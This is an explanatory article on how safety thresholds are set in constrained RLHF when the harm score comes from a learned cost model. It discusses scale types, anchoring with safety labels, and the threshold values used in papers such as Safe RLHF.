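# How to set numerical safety thresholds when the harm scale is itself learned

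## Learned harm scores and the limits placed on them

A harm score is a number that a trained model assigns to a piece of text, with higher numbers meaning more harmful text. Human raters read pairs of chatbot answers and mark the more harmful one in each pair, and a training algorithm adjusts the scoring model until its scores fit those choices as well as possible. Some methods for making language models safer then train a language model to be helpful while keeping its average harm score at or below a limit, or cost threshold, that the developers choose.

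Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind in *Safe RLHF* (2023), and researchers still build on it. For instance, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a new training algorithm on the same problem, using harm scores from a model that Dai's group published.

### From comparisons to scores

A language model can give many different answers to the same prompt, some far more probable than others. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer, and training changes those probabilities.

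The usual way to train a chatbot on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages. Developers first fine-tune a general language model on example instructions with good responses, which produces the reference model. Next they show raters two answers to the same prompt, record which one the raters prefer, and train a second model, the reward model, to score preferred answers higher. Finally, starting from the reference model, they train the chatbot's model, called the policy, to give answers that earn high rewards, and subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts from the reference model. Without the penalty, training tends to produce answers that score well but that people would not like.

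A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, links the scores to the raters' choices. If answer A has score $s_A$ and answer B has score $s_B$, the probability that raters pick A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

The predicted probability that raters pick one item over another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring item a 73% chance of being picked, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Scores of 5 and 4 therefore lead to the same prediction as −12 and −13. The training algorithm fits the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

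### Why harm gets a score of its own

One reward model can in principle cover everything raters care about, but problems arise when two of those things conflict. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A full, well-organised answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, so a rater who has to pick a single "better" answer must trade helpfulness off against harm, and different raters will do this differently.

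Dai and colleagues therefore asked raters to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The raters first labelled each answer safe or unsafe, depending on whether it posed a risk in any of 14 categories such as hate speech, financial crime or self-harm. They then ranked the answers to each prompt once for each quality. Raters agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. Separating the judgements thus improved agreement modestly. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time.

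The two sets of rankings train a reward model, which scores helpfulness, and a cost model, which produces the harm score. The cost model also learns from the safety labels.

### The constrained problem and its multiplier

With two scores in hand, developers can treat harm as a condition to meet. Write $R$ for the reward of an answer, $C$ for its harm score and $d$ for the limit. The training problem is then

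$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the training prompts and over the answers that the policy gives to them. Dai and colleagues began with a stricter condition, under which every single answer had to stay at or below zero. They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and settled for the average. (A warning for anyone who reads the original: Dai and colleagues put $d$ on the other side of the inequality, so that the limit in their notation is $-d$. Pandit and colleagues write it as above.)

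An ordinary training algorithm can push a quantity up, but it has no built-in means of respecting a condition. The standard remedy is to fold the condition into the quantity, using a weight $\lambda$ that mathematicians call a Lagrange multiplier:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] - d)$$

Training now alternates between changing the policy slightly to raise this expression and changing $\lambda$. While the average harm score is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises, and harm counts for more in the next change to the policy. Once the average drops below the limit, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness counts for more. In Dai and colleagues' version, the logarithm of $\lambda$ changes at each step by the learning rate times the current $\lambda$ times the amount by which the average exceeds the limit. Their first round of training started with $\lambda = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.01. Training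 takes a great many steps, and with these values a single step would raise $\lambda$ to about 1.02 if the average were 2 points over the limit, or lower it to about 0.98 if the average were 2 points under.

When training settles with the average harm score right at the limit, the multiplier is roughly how many reward points of helpfulness the developers would lose for each harm-score point they tightened the limit by. Economists call this a shadow price. A multiplier close to zero means the limit doesn't reduce helpfulness, because the policy would have stayed under it anyway.

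Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The very low and very high weights sacrificed one aim to the other, and even the moderate ones, 1 and 2, did less well than the multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge. After three rounds of the full procedure, human raters marked 2.45% of the answers on the evaluation prompts as harmful, down from 53.08% for the starting model. These figures come from people's labels, not from the cost model's scores. Each round also brought new data, new scoring models and, from the second round on, prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers, so the drop is not evidence for any particular value of the limit.

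Later work has mostly changed how training enforces the condition. Pandit and colleagues object that the multiplier enforces the limit only on average over training, and they replace it with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average harm score exceeds $d$. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and balances reward against the harm score while the model generates its answer. The choice of $d$ has received much less attention. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* describes it only as "user-specified".

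Simple arithmetic shows why the choice of limit deserves more attention. If every harm score and the limit are multiplied by 10, the same policies pass and the multiplier is a tenth of its former size. But if 5 is added to every harm score and the limit stays the same, the limit becomes 5 points stricter, and training will produce a different policy. The new scores still fit the raters' comparisons exactly as well as the old ones, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, which haven't changed.

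### What kind of scale is it?

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales by the changes one can make to their numbers without losing information. Three of the types matter for learned harm scores.

Places in a race form an ordinal scale. They give the order of the runners but not the gaps between them, so any relabelling that keeps the order would work as well. Temperature in Celsius is on an interval scale. Equal differences in degrees represent equal differences in temperature, but the zero is a convention, and multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32 gives Fahrenheit, which works just as well. Mass in kilograms is on a ratio scale because its zero means no mass, and only the size of the unit can be chosen freely.

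This leads to a test for statements that contain numbers. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, call a numerical statement meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permitted rescaling. Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*, illustrate the test with the claim that 80 degrees is twice as hot as 40. The claim is true in Fahrenheit, but the same two temperatures in Celsius are 26.67 and 4.44, a ratio of about six. Its truth depends on the choice of scale, so it fails the test. A meaningful statement can still be false. "I weigh a thousand times what I weighed last year" is false in both pounds and kilograms, so it passes the test.

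Averages need particular care because the usual limit is set on an average. Comparing two averages is meaningful on an interval scale but not on an ordinal one. Suppose one team's two runners finish first and sixth, and another team's finish third and fifth. The first team has the better average place, 3.5 against 4. Relabeling sixth place as 60 keeps the order intact but raises the first team's average to 30.5, so the second team now has the better average.

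*Measured Inference* (Mayo-Wilson, 2025) traces a dispute of nearly eighty years between those who think the scale type should dictate which statistics people use and those who think any statistic may be computed from any numbers. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal data often gives fruitful results. Mayo-Wilson takes a middle position that people may compute whatever they like from the data, but need to argue that the scale supports any conclusion about what the data measure. This position suits harm scores well, since it lets people average them but requires such an argument before they conclude that a policy does a tolerable amount of harm.

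Suppes and Zinnes prove that Bradley–Terry scores in the form given above are fixed except for a constant that can be added to all of them. They call this a difference scale. It is slightly tighter than an interval scale because the formula also fixes the unit, with one point being the gap that produces a 73% preference. The statement "Policy A has an average harm score 2 points below policy B's" is therefore meaningful. If comparisons are the only data, "Policy A has an average harm score of at most $d$" is not meaningful, because the choice of constant can make it true or false. Dai and colleagues use their safety labels to set the zero point.

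The unit itself depends on the choice of formula. Other formulas would fit the same comparisons, including some that put scores on a ratio scale, and Suppes and Zinnes see computational convenience as the only objective ground for choosing among them. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports a similar objection to the statistical models behind many school tests and AI benchmarks, which is that stretching the hidden trait in any way that preserves order gives an equally valid model. A sceptic could therefore hold that a harm score is ordinal until someone shows otherwise. The 73% reading partly answers this, since one can check it against raters' choices, but only for the kinds of answers they compared.

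The zero point of a learned scale is arbitrary in practice too. *Rating the Raters* (2026) built one hate-speech scale from human annotations and another from language model annotations. The two scales ranked comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916. But to compare the scales directly, the researchers had to choose one survey item as an anchor and shift the human scale by a constant until that item had the same value on both. Without that shift, a limit carried from one scale to the other would have marked a different level of harm, however well the rankings agreed.

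### What a limit needs from its scale

Limits can still be set on scales with a conventional zero. A rule that a refrigerator must stay below 5 degrees Celsius works because "Celsius" specifies one of the permitted scales, and anyone with a decent thermometer can reproduce it. Speed limits work for the same reason. The kilometre and the hour are defined independently of the limit, so a town can lower its limit from 50 to 30 without changing what a kilometre per hour is, and a driver who doubts the radar gun can ask who calibrated it and against what. Suppes and Zinnes describe such a chain of comparisons for a chemist's sample of 1.679 grams. The sample was compared with the gram weight in the laboratory's set, which the set's maker had certified against the standard kilogram near Paris. Roberts and colleagues use the psychologist Jana Uher's term for this property, "numerical traceability",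 meaning a documented connection from a value to a known standard. Uher argues that many scores in psychology lack it and get their meaning only from comparisons within one sample of people.

The unit of a learned harm score is harder to fix than the kilometre. The obvious candidate for defining it is the cost model, which depends on particular raters, prompts and training settings, and which developers replace from time to time.

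Toxicology is a useful comparison because toxicologists have a fixed unit of measurement, which AI developers lack. A milligram of a chemical per kilogram of body weight is the same quantity in every laboratory. The unit does not determine how many milligrams are too many, however, so toxicologists have had to develop explicit procedures for deriving a permitted dose from a stated amount of harm, with allowances for uncertainty.

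## What fixes the zero and the unit of a learned harm score

The meaning of a harm score's zero and unit depends on how the cost model is trained.

Dai and colleagues built their cost model from LLaMA-7B, a general language model. They replaced its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The new layer's weights start out random, so the number means nothing at first. For each prompt they collected three to six different answers, which gives 3 to 15 pairs to compare. Training goes through all the pairs twice, adjusting the weights after each batch to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the scores fit the raters' judgements.

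### A separate zero for every prompt

Suppose raters marked answer $y_w$ as more harmful than answer $y_l$ to the same prompt $x$. The comparison term of the loss for this pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry formula again. If $y_w$ scores 2 points higher, the model gives the raters' choice a probability of 88% and the term is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 12% and the term is 2.13.

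Raters only compare answers to the same prompt, so any function of the prompt, $f(x)$, can be added to the scores and will cancel in every comparison. Suppose a cost model scores two answers about burglary 4 and 1, and two bread recipes −3 and −4. Subtracting 6 from the burglary scores and adding 5 to the bread scores gives −2 and −5 for burglary, and 2 and 1 for bread. The new scores fit the raters' choices equally well, although both recipes now count as more harmful than either burglary answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the zero of a comparison-trained score "is arbitrary for each prompt", and recommends judging such models by their accuracy on new pairs, their calibration and their effects in use.

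This scale is looser than the difference scale of Suppes and Zinnes, which has one free constant. One constant is enough when chains of comparisons link all the items. Here, no comparison links an answer about burglary to a bread recipe, so each prompt has its own free constant, $f(x)$. The difference between two policies' average scores is still meaningful if both policies answer the same prompts, because $f(x)$ adds the same amount to both averages. Averages over different sets of prompts are not comparable.

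The free constants affect constrained training in only one place. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* derives the best policy for a fixed multiplier $\lambda$. It gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{(R(x,y) - \lambda C(x,y))/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from it. Adding $f(x)$ to $C$ multiplies this expression by the same factor for every answer to a prompt, and the factor disappears once the probabilities are made to add up to one. What remains is the check of the average harm score against the limit, which determines $\lambda$. If $f(x)$ averages $m$ over the prompts, adding it has exactly the effect of tightening the limit by $m$ points. Comparisons thus settle everything about the training problem except how strict a given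 limit is.

In practice a cost model uses one set of weights for all prompts, so similar prompts tend to get similar zero levels. But those levels depend on the random starting weights and on how the network generalises, and the comparisons do not correct them.

### The virtual answer on the boundary

Dai and colleagues add the raters' safety labels to the loss. Write $s = +1$ for an answer labelled harmful and $s = -1$ for one labelled safe. The loss for a pair becomes

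$$-\log \sigma(C_w - C_l) \;-\; \log \sigma(s_w C_w) \;-\; \log \sigma(s_l C_l)$$

with $C_w$ and $C_l$ short for the two scores. They interpret the added label terms as further comparisons. Imagine, for every prompt, a virtual answer that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a score of 0. A "harmful" label then counts as a judgement that the real answer is more harmful than the virtual one, and a "safe" label as the opposite judgement. Nobody has to write the virtual answer or know what it would contain.

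The virtual answer has the same score for every prompt, which makes scores comparable across prompts. If raters labelled both bread recipes safe, scores of 2 and 1 would add 2.13 and 1.31 to the loss, while scores of −3 and −4 would add only 0.05 and 0.02.

Dai and colleagues also tried using the output of a plain safety classifier, trained without comparisons, as the harm score. The resulting policy was much less harmless than the one produced with the combined loss. They observe that a cost model without the labels gives no basis for adjusting the multiplier, so the method falls back on a fixed weight for harm. Their design therefore uses the comparisons to determine which changes to the policy reduce harm, and the labels to determine when harm is low enough.

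### What zero and −3 mean

Under the label terms, the predicted probability that a rater labels an answer harmful is $\sigma(C)$.

| Harm score | Predicted chance of a "harmful" label |
|---|---|
| 3 | 95.3% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −1 | 26.9% |
| −3 | 4.7% |
| −6 | 0.25% |
| −12 | 0.0006% |

A score of zero therefore marks an answer that raters would label harmful half of the time when they check it against the 14 categories. The categories include terrorism and child abuse, but also vulgar language, adult content, lying, and "controversial topics, politics". If the developers dropped politics from the list, many of the same political answers would move to the other side of zero. The zero point also depends on who the raters are. Dai and colleagues kept the 70 of about 200 candidates who matched the researchers' own answers at least 90% of the time on a test, so the zero point partly reflects the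 researchers' judgment.

An even split gives a score of zero. It can arise because raters disagree about an answer, or because they all agree but the cost model can't tell that answer apart from others that got the opposite label.

A score of −3 means a 4.7% chance of a harmful label only if the model is calibrated, so that about 4.7% of answers with scores near −3 actually get that label. The published test results don't show whether it is. The sign of the score matched the raters' label for 84.5% to 95.6% of test answers, depending on the training round. Doubling every score would not change any signs, but it would move an answer from −3 to −6 and lower its predicted chance of a harmful label from 4.7% to 0.25%. An average score of −3 over many answers also does not mean that 4.7% of them are harmful, because the conversion from score to probability applies to each answer separately.

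Pandit and colleagues doubt that even the zero is correctly placed. When raters compare two harmless answers, the comparison term raises the score of the slightly worse one. A prompt with $k$ answers has $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ labels, so they argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. They construct an example with five answers in which a safe answer gets a positive score.

The argument doesn't quite fit the loss above, because the label terms there also run over pairs, so with five answers each label counts four times. Suppose all five answers are safe and all scores start at zero. The answer raters consider most harmful appears in four comparisons, and each pushes its score up with a strength of 0.5, measured by how fast the loss changes, for a total of 2. If its label counted only once, it would push down with 0.5 and the score would rise above zero. Because the label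 counts four times, it pushes down with 2, which balances the comparisons at the start and outweighs them as soon as the other scores fall. If each answer's score could be adjusted independently, consistent data of this kind would never leave a safe answer above zero.

Real cost models do make such mistakes. In one example from Pandit and colleagues, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the response says it can't be done without a lockpick and recommends calling a locksmith. The response was labeled "safe", but the Safe RLHF cost model scored it 0.80, on the unsafe side. A refusal that called a request "dangerous and unethical" scored 0.70. Pandit and colleagues attribute these scores to the model's sensitivity to alarming words, which is a more convincing explanation than the arithmetic of pairs.

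### One point measures agreement, not severity

A one-point gap, which produces a 73% preference, measures how reliably raters agree on which answer is worse, but it does not directly measure how much worse that answer is.

Suppose two soup recipes are identical except that one ends with a crude insult, and 95% of raters mark that one as more harmful. Their harm scores then differ by 2.9 points. Now suppose one of two answers about cleaning products wrongly describes a poisonous mixture as safe. Many raters don't know the chemistry, so only 60% mark that answer as more harmful, and the scores differ by 0.4 points. The insult therefore changes the harm score about seven times as much as the false safety claim does.

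Grave harms are often obvious, so agreement and severity tend to go together to some extent. But raters would agree almost unanimously about the two soups, just as they would about bomb-making instructions and a refusal, so both pairs get large gaps. Raters could correct this by comparing the bomb instructions with the insulting recipe, but they never compare answers to different prompts. The safety labels don't help, because raters can only mark an answer as harmful, not say how harmful it is.

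The raters' 66.5% agreement on safety indicates roughly how large a point is. If every pair of answers had the same gap in score and raters judged independently, that rate would mean raters split about 79 to 21 on each pair, which corresponds to a gap of 1.3 points. Under those assumptions, a limit of −3 is more than twice as far from zero as two typical answers are from each other.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a later dataset, also records separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. It comes with a cost model and a separate "severity-sensitive" moderation model.

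### When raters miss the harm

In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) calls a comparison "hard because hidden" when the two answers differ greatly but the difference is hard to notice, as in the poison example. A comparison is "hard because close" when the two answers are about equally good. Raters split nearly evenly in both cases, so a Bradley–Terry model infers a small gap in both.

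Xing writes the log-odds of a rater's choice as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta \Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference the rater would see after full consideration, $\beta$ is the attention the rater gives to the pair (not the drift penalty above), and $\eta$ is a leaning unrelated to the question, such as a preference for familiar formats. If there are no such leanings and attention is the same for every pair, the fitted scores are the true ones multiplied by $\beta$. The ranking is then right, but the unit depends on how much attention the raters gave. A difference of 4 points would shrink to 2 if a tired group of raters gave half as much attention.

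Uneven attention does more damage because it can reverse the ranking. In Xing's example, restated here for harm, three answers A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0. Raters judge A more harmful than B 60% of the time, A more harmful than C 60% of the time, and B more harmful than C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but when all three pairs are equally common in the data, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B as more harmful than A. B's large margin over C pushes its score far above C's, while A beats both of the others only narrowly.

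More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. If raters' attention and leanings can vary freely from pair to pair, their choices are compatible with any ranking of the answers. Even when raters have no leanings, halving their attention roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed to tell which of two answers is worse.

It is unclear how much this affects actual harm scores. Xing's evidence from practice comes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers they prefer. The votes contain more circular patterns than chance would explain, and no single score can reproduce such patterns. These votes concern general preference, but harm scores seem at least as vulnerable, because raters can easily overlook a dangerous error in a fluent answer, and those who do will also label the answer safe.

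### A penalty that compresses the scale

If every rater agrees that one answer in a pair is harmful and the other safe, the loss keeps falling as the two scores move apart, so no finite gap minimizes it. The final gap depends on when training stops and on other technical settings.

To stabilise training, Dai and colleagues add to the loss a penalty of $\mu$ times the average squared score. They set $\mu$ to 0 in the first round and to 0.01 in the two later rounds. With $\mu$ at 0.01 and freely adjustable scores, the unanimous pair settles at about +3.4 and −3.4. The safe answer then has a predicted 3.3% chance of a harmful label, although no rater would give it one. The penalty alone therefore makes very safe answers look riskier than they are. In this simplified case, unanimous labels can't push a score below about −3.4, which is close to a limit of −3. Answers that raters repeatedly rank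 as less harmful than other safe answers can score lower.

Without safety labels, the penalty also determines where zero falls for each prompt. Adding the same number to every score for a prompt doesn't change the comparison term, so only the penalty determines that number, and squared scores are smallest when the scores average zero. If the scores could be adjusted freely, zero would then mean "as harmful as the average training answer to this prompt". The burglary answers, which differ by 3 points, would score about 1.5 and −1.5, and the bread recipes about 0.5 and −0.5. The less harmful burglary answer would pass a limit of zero, while one of the recipes would fail it.

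### Limits on scores without safety labels

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) drop the label terms and train their cost model on comparisons only. They object that the label terms "artificially inflate" the scores of harmful answers and deflate those of harmless ones. They still set numerical limits, trying 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, and their plots mark zero as the line above which an answer counts as harmful.

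The objection is partly right. Label terms do push scores apart, and without them a point has its plain Bradley–Terry meaning. But they also connect zero to a judgement that someone made, and Chittepu and colleagues describe no other anchor. They say they use Dai and colleagues' code and settings unless otherwise stated, so the squared-score penalty may anchor zero. However, those settings include penalty weights of both 0 and 0.01, and the paper doesn't specify which applies. A weight of 0.01 would put zero near the average training answer for each prompt, while a weight of 0 would leave its position as a by-product of the training run.

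In either case, we can't read a limit of −12 from the table above as about six harmful labels per million answers. The same problem affects the paper's counts of safe answers, which depend on the sign of the score. Its head-to-head results don't depend on the zero. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4o-mini rated the new method's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%.

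A later paper from the same laboratory, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, also reports standard Bradley–Terry training, without giving a reason or describing another anchor. It sets the limit at −4 for a Llama model and 0.8 for a Qwen model. On a scale anchored with safety labels, these limits would mean a 1.8% and a 69% chance of a harmful label, which are unreasonably different standards for two chatbots. The paper justifies the numbers by each model's initial average score, so the limits are relative to a starting point. The final evaluation uses the cost model published by Dai's group, whose project anchored its zero with labels, rather than the model to which the limit applies, which has no stated anchor.

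Both papers train on BeaverTails, which includes safety labels. They could have kept the pure comparison loss and then used the labels to find the boundary between safe and unsafe on the finished scale. A single correction would not remove the separate shifts for each prompt, but it would at least show how large they are.

### Scores with more anchors

Pandit and colleagues learn the harm score from labels instead of comparisons. Their cost model is a classifier that outputs a probability between 0 and 1, and it matches human safety judgements about 92% of the time. If the probabilities are calibrated, their average is the expected share of answers that would get a harmful label, so a limit of 0.02 would mean an expected share of at most 2%. However, the score represents severity no better than before. Their labelling rule also counts any information that could help someone do harm as unsafe,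 whatever the user's intention, which again moves the boundary between safe and unsafe.

One can also keep the comparisons and add a second fixed point. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that raters' judgements are equally noisy for every answer, and the size of that noise defines the unit. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets the noise differ between answers, and proves that comparisons then determine neither the zero nor the unit. Its model therefore also learns, for each answer, the probability that the score exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. These anchors set the zero and the unit, much as the freezing and boiling points of water do for a thermometer.

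For harm, the thresholds might be "some risk" at 0 and "serious risk" at 2. Suppose 84% of raters place an answer above the lower threshold and 50% place it above the upper one. If judgements follow a bell curve, its centre and standard deviation are both 2. If 98% place another answer above the lower threshold and 50% place it above the upper one, the centre is again 2 but the standard deviation is only 1. Raters judge the two answers equally harmful on average but disagree more about the first. A single yes-or-no label can't separate average harm from disagreement.

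*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) argues that relative scores make it hard to set a "trusted acceptance threshold". Its model scores the general quality of answers by assigning a probability to each of a series of grades. The chance that raters prefer one answer to another is modelled as the chance that a grade drawn for the first is higher than a grade drawn for the second. Some training answers are also labelled good, normal or bad, and training concentrates their probability in the matching range of grades. Anchoring the grades with these labels had little effect on ranking ability, changing average accuracy across four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 percentage points, depending on model size.

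A harm score built this way could measure severity by the grade and disagreement among raters by the spread of the probabilities. If half the raters considered an answer lethal and half considered it harmless, the probabilities would have two peaks instead of producing a middling score. Developers could then limit the probability of the worst grade without averaging grades whose spacing nobody has established.

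## Where the threshold values come from

Published limits on learned harm scores include 0, −3, −4 and 0.8. Developers explain few of these numbers, and their explanations rarely concern how much harm a policy may do.

### The labelled boundary, and then −3

A limit of zero is easy to justify if safety labels place zero at the boundary between safe and harmful. Dai and colleagues used zero in their first round of training, then lowered the limit to −3 for the second and third rounds without giving a reason. They describe the limit only as a way to "exert control over the probability of generating harmful responses".

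The limit of −3 may have been chosen because the first round had made the model so much safer that a limit of zero no longer restricted it. That seems more likely to me than a hidden target of about 5%, although a single answer with a score of −3 does have a 4.7% predicted chance of a harmful label.

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, scored the first-round model's answers to 2,000 test prompts and found an average of −11.64, although training had required only zero. Even a threshold of −3 would have had no effect on those prompts. But by the later rounds, Dai and colleagues had added prompts written to provoke harmful answers, and their new cost models had a penalty that kept scores closer to zero, so −3 may well have restricted those rounds.

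The measurement also shows that a trained policy's average score can be far from the limit used in training. The first-round model's average score was almost 12 points away from the limit of zero.

### Zero for simplicity

Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, set the limit to zero "for simplicity". A theorem proved for zero also holds for any other limit, because requiring an average of at most −3, for example, is the same as adding 3 to every score and requiring an average of at most zero.

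The convention begins to matter once the method uses safety labels. Wei and colleagues assume that an answer with harm score $C$ gets a harmful label with probability $\sigma(C)$, which fixes zero as the score at which that probability is one half. Their algorithm samples answers from the reference model, collects several labels for each, and converts each answer's share of harmful labels back into a score. A share of 5%, for example, becomes −2.9. It then averages these scores, giving more weight to answers that the new policy produces more often than the reference model does, and uses the average to raise or lower the multiplier.

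Safety datasets often have only one label per answer, so the share of labels that mark an answer harmful is either 0 or 1. The corresponding scores would be infinite, so the algorithm limits them to a range, say −5 to 5. The average then stays at or below zero as long as harmful answers make up no more than half of the weighted total. A policy can produce fewer harmful answers than this limit allows, but few developers would knowingly set the limit at half.

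Liu and colleagues also use zero, without giving a reason. Their algorithm trains models with different multipliers and returns the one with the highest average reward among those that meet the limit. The choice of limit therefore decides which model wins:

| Model | Average reward | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| First-round Safe RLHF model | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| New method, multiplier 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
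| New method, multiplier 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

With a limit of zero, the best model is the one trained with a multiplier of 0.4. With a limit of −1, it would be the one trained with a multiplier of 1, and with a limit of −10, only the older Safe RLHF model would pass. The 0.4 model's harm scores averaged −0.58, with a spread of 16.70. If they followed a bell curve, about 49% of its answers would fall on the harmful side of zero.

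*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to models that take images as well as text. It keeps the original condition that every answer should score at most zero and gives no new argument for choosing zero. Its dataset grades harmful answers as minor, moderate or severe, which could have supported a limit specifically on severe harm.

### Limits based on the model's own score

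*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* explains that its limits, −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen, are based on each model's starting score. The limits therefore depend on how each model already behaves, which may not match how much harm is acceptable.

The rule is still useful in practice, because a limit far above a model's current score changes nothing, and no amount of training or selection can satisfy one that is far too low. The researchers show this with a series of limits for the Llama model. For each prompt, the model writes 20 answers, and the system picks the one with the highest reward minus $\lambda$ times its harm score. The researchers estimate the multiplier $\lambda$ for each limit from 2,000 separate prompts.

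| Limit | Multiplier | Average harm score reached |
|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | 0.000 | −3.503 |
| −3.00 | 0.000 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | none | not achievable |

With a multiplier of zero, the system picks the most helpful of the 20 answers, and the average harm score is −3.503. Limits of −2 and −3 therefore have no effect. Below −3.503, each tightening of the limit lowers the reward more than the one before. Multiplying a quarter-point step by the multipliers at its two ends gives a rough range for the reward points lost, after allowing for the penalty on drifting from the reference model. The loss is between 0.07 and 0.15 points from −3.75 to −4, between 0.15 and 0.42 from −4 to −4.25, and between 0.42 and 4.3 from −4.25 to −4.5.

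At a limit of −4.5, helpfulness has almost no effect on the choice, and the system picks nearly the least harmful answer every time. A limit of −5 fails because too few of the 20 candidates score that low. Using a different model, or 200 candidates instead of 20, could change the lowest limit the system can meet.

Most of the averages are about 0.13 below the limit because the researchers deliberately overestimate the multiplier. They recompute it on 10,000 random resamples of the prompts and use a value near the top of the resulting range, in case the prompts in actual use differ from the ones they sampled.

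The paper presents the series as evidence that its choice of −4 is "principled rather than arbitrary". The series shows that the method can meet a range of limits and what is lost by meeting each one. But −3.75 and −4.25 pass the same test, and the table doesn't show how harmful the answers are at any of these limits.

The rest of the paper gives reason to worry about that. The researchers also score the same system with the cost model published by Dai's group, and there they describe its answers at a multiplier of zero as "highly harmful". Yet on their own cost model that system averages −3.503, so it would have passed a limit of −3 by about 0.5.

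A second check, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, found almost no difference in harmlessness between a multiplier of zero, the calibrated multiplier and a larger one. The researchers attribute this to the judge, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. This suggests that it rated overall quality both times instead of separating the two. They may be right, but the change from −3.503 to −4.131 was also small. When two answers differ by that much (0.63 points), raters identify the more harmful one only about 65% of the time.

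The multipliers also complicate the comparison between the two models. The calibrated value was 0.6 for Llama and 2.0 for Qwen. If the scores have similar units for both models, the limit of 0.8 was harder to meet, even though it looks far more lenient.

### Limits stated as a share or a comparison

A limit can also be deliberately set relative to a reference policy. In the experiment in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) maximise safety and require a minimum of helpfulness, reversing the usual roles. Their reference policy chooses probabilistically between two existing answers to each prompt, and its average helpfulness score is −0.887. Always choosing the more helpful answer would raise the average to about −0.545. They require the trained policy to close at least 70% of that gap, which puts the minimum at −0.647.

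The resulting policy scored −0.648 on the training data, slightly below the minimum, and −0.629 on the test data. Its safety score also rose, from −1.90 to −1.60 on the training data.

A limit set as a share of the gap between two scores doesn't depend on the scale's zero or unit. Adding 5 to every score moves both ends of the gap and the limit by 5, and doubling every score doubles all three. The share also stays valid if the scores for each prompt are shifted by a different amount, which would make an absolute limit meaningless. For the Llama series above, where the lowest achievable score is −4.52, a 70% rule would put the limit at about −4.21. The researchers chose −4, which requires about half of the possible reduction.

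The method gives no reason to choose 70% over another value. Latham and Moharrami say that their threshold is "not an externally calibrated welfare floor", and that an absolute threshold would need a specified zero point. The gap also depends on which answers are available. If both answers to every prompt were dangerous, a policy could cover 100% of the gap and still be dangerous.

Wei and colleagues propose another relative limit in a second version of their method, which doesn't use the Bradley–Terry model. It caps the probability that raters would find the policy's answer more harmful than the reference model's. Comparing the reference model with itself gives 50%, so a cap of 20% would require a clear improvement. People can understand this number without knowing how a cost model works, and raters can check it directly. But how safe the policy must be still depends on the reference model,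 so a 20% cap may be too lax if that model is very harmful and needlessly strict if it is nearly harmless.

### Inherited numbers

Some limits persist because earlier researchers used them. OpenAI's Safety Gym, released in 2019, is a set of simulated tasks in which robots have to reach goals without running into hazards. OpenAI's researchers compared algorithms at a limit of 25 time steps with a safety violation per 1,000-step episode. The same number later became the default for standard algorithms in OmniSafe, a toolkit from the Peking University group that also developed Safe RLHF.

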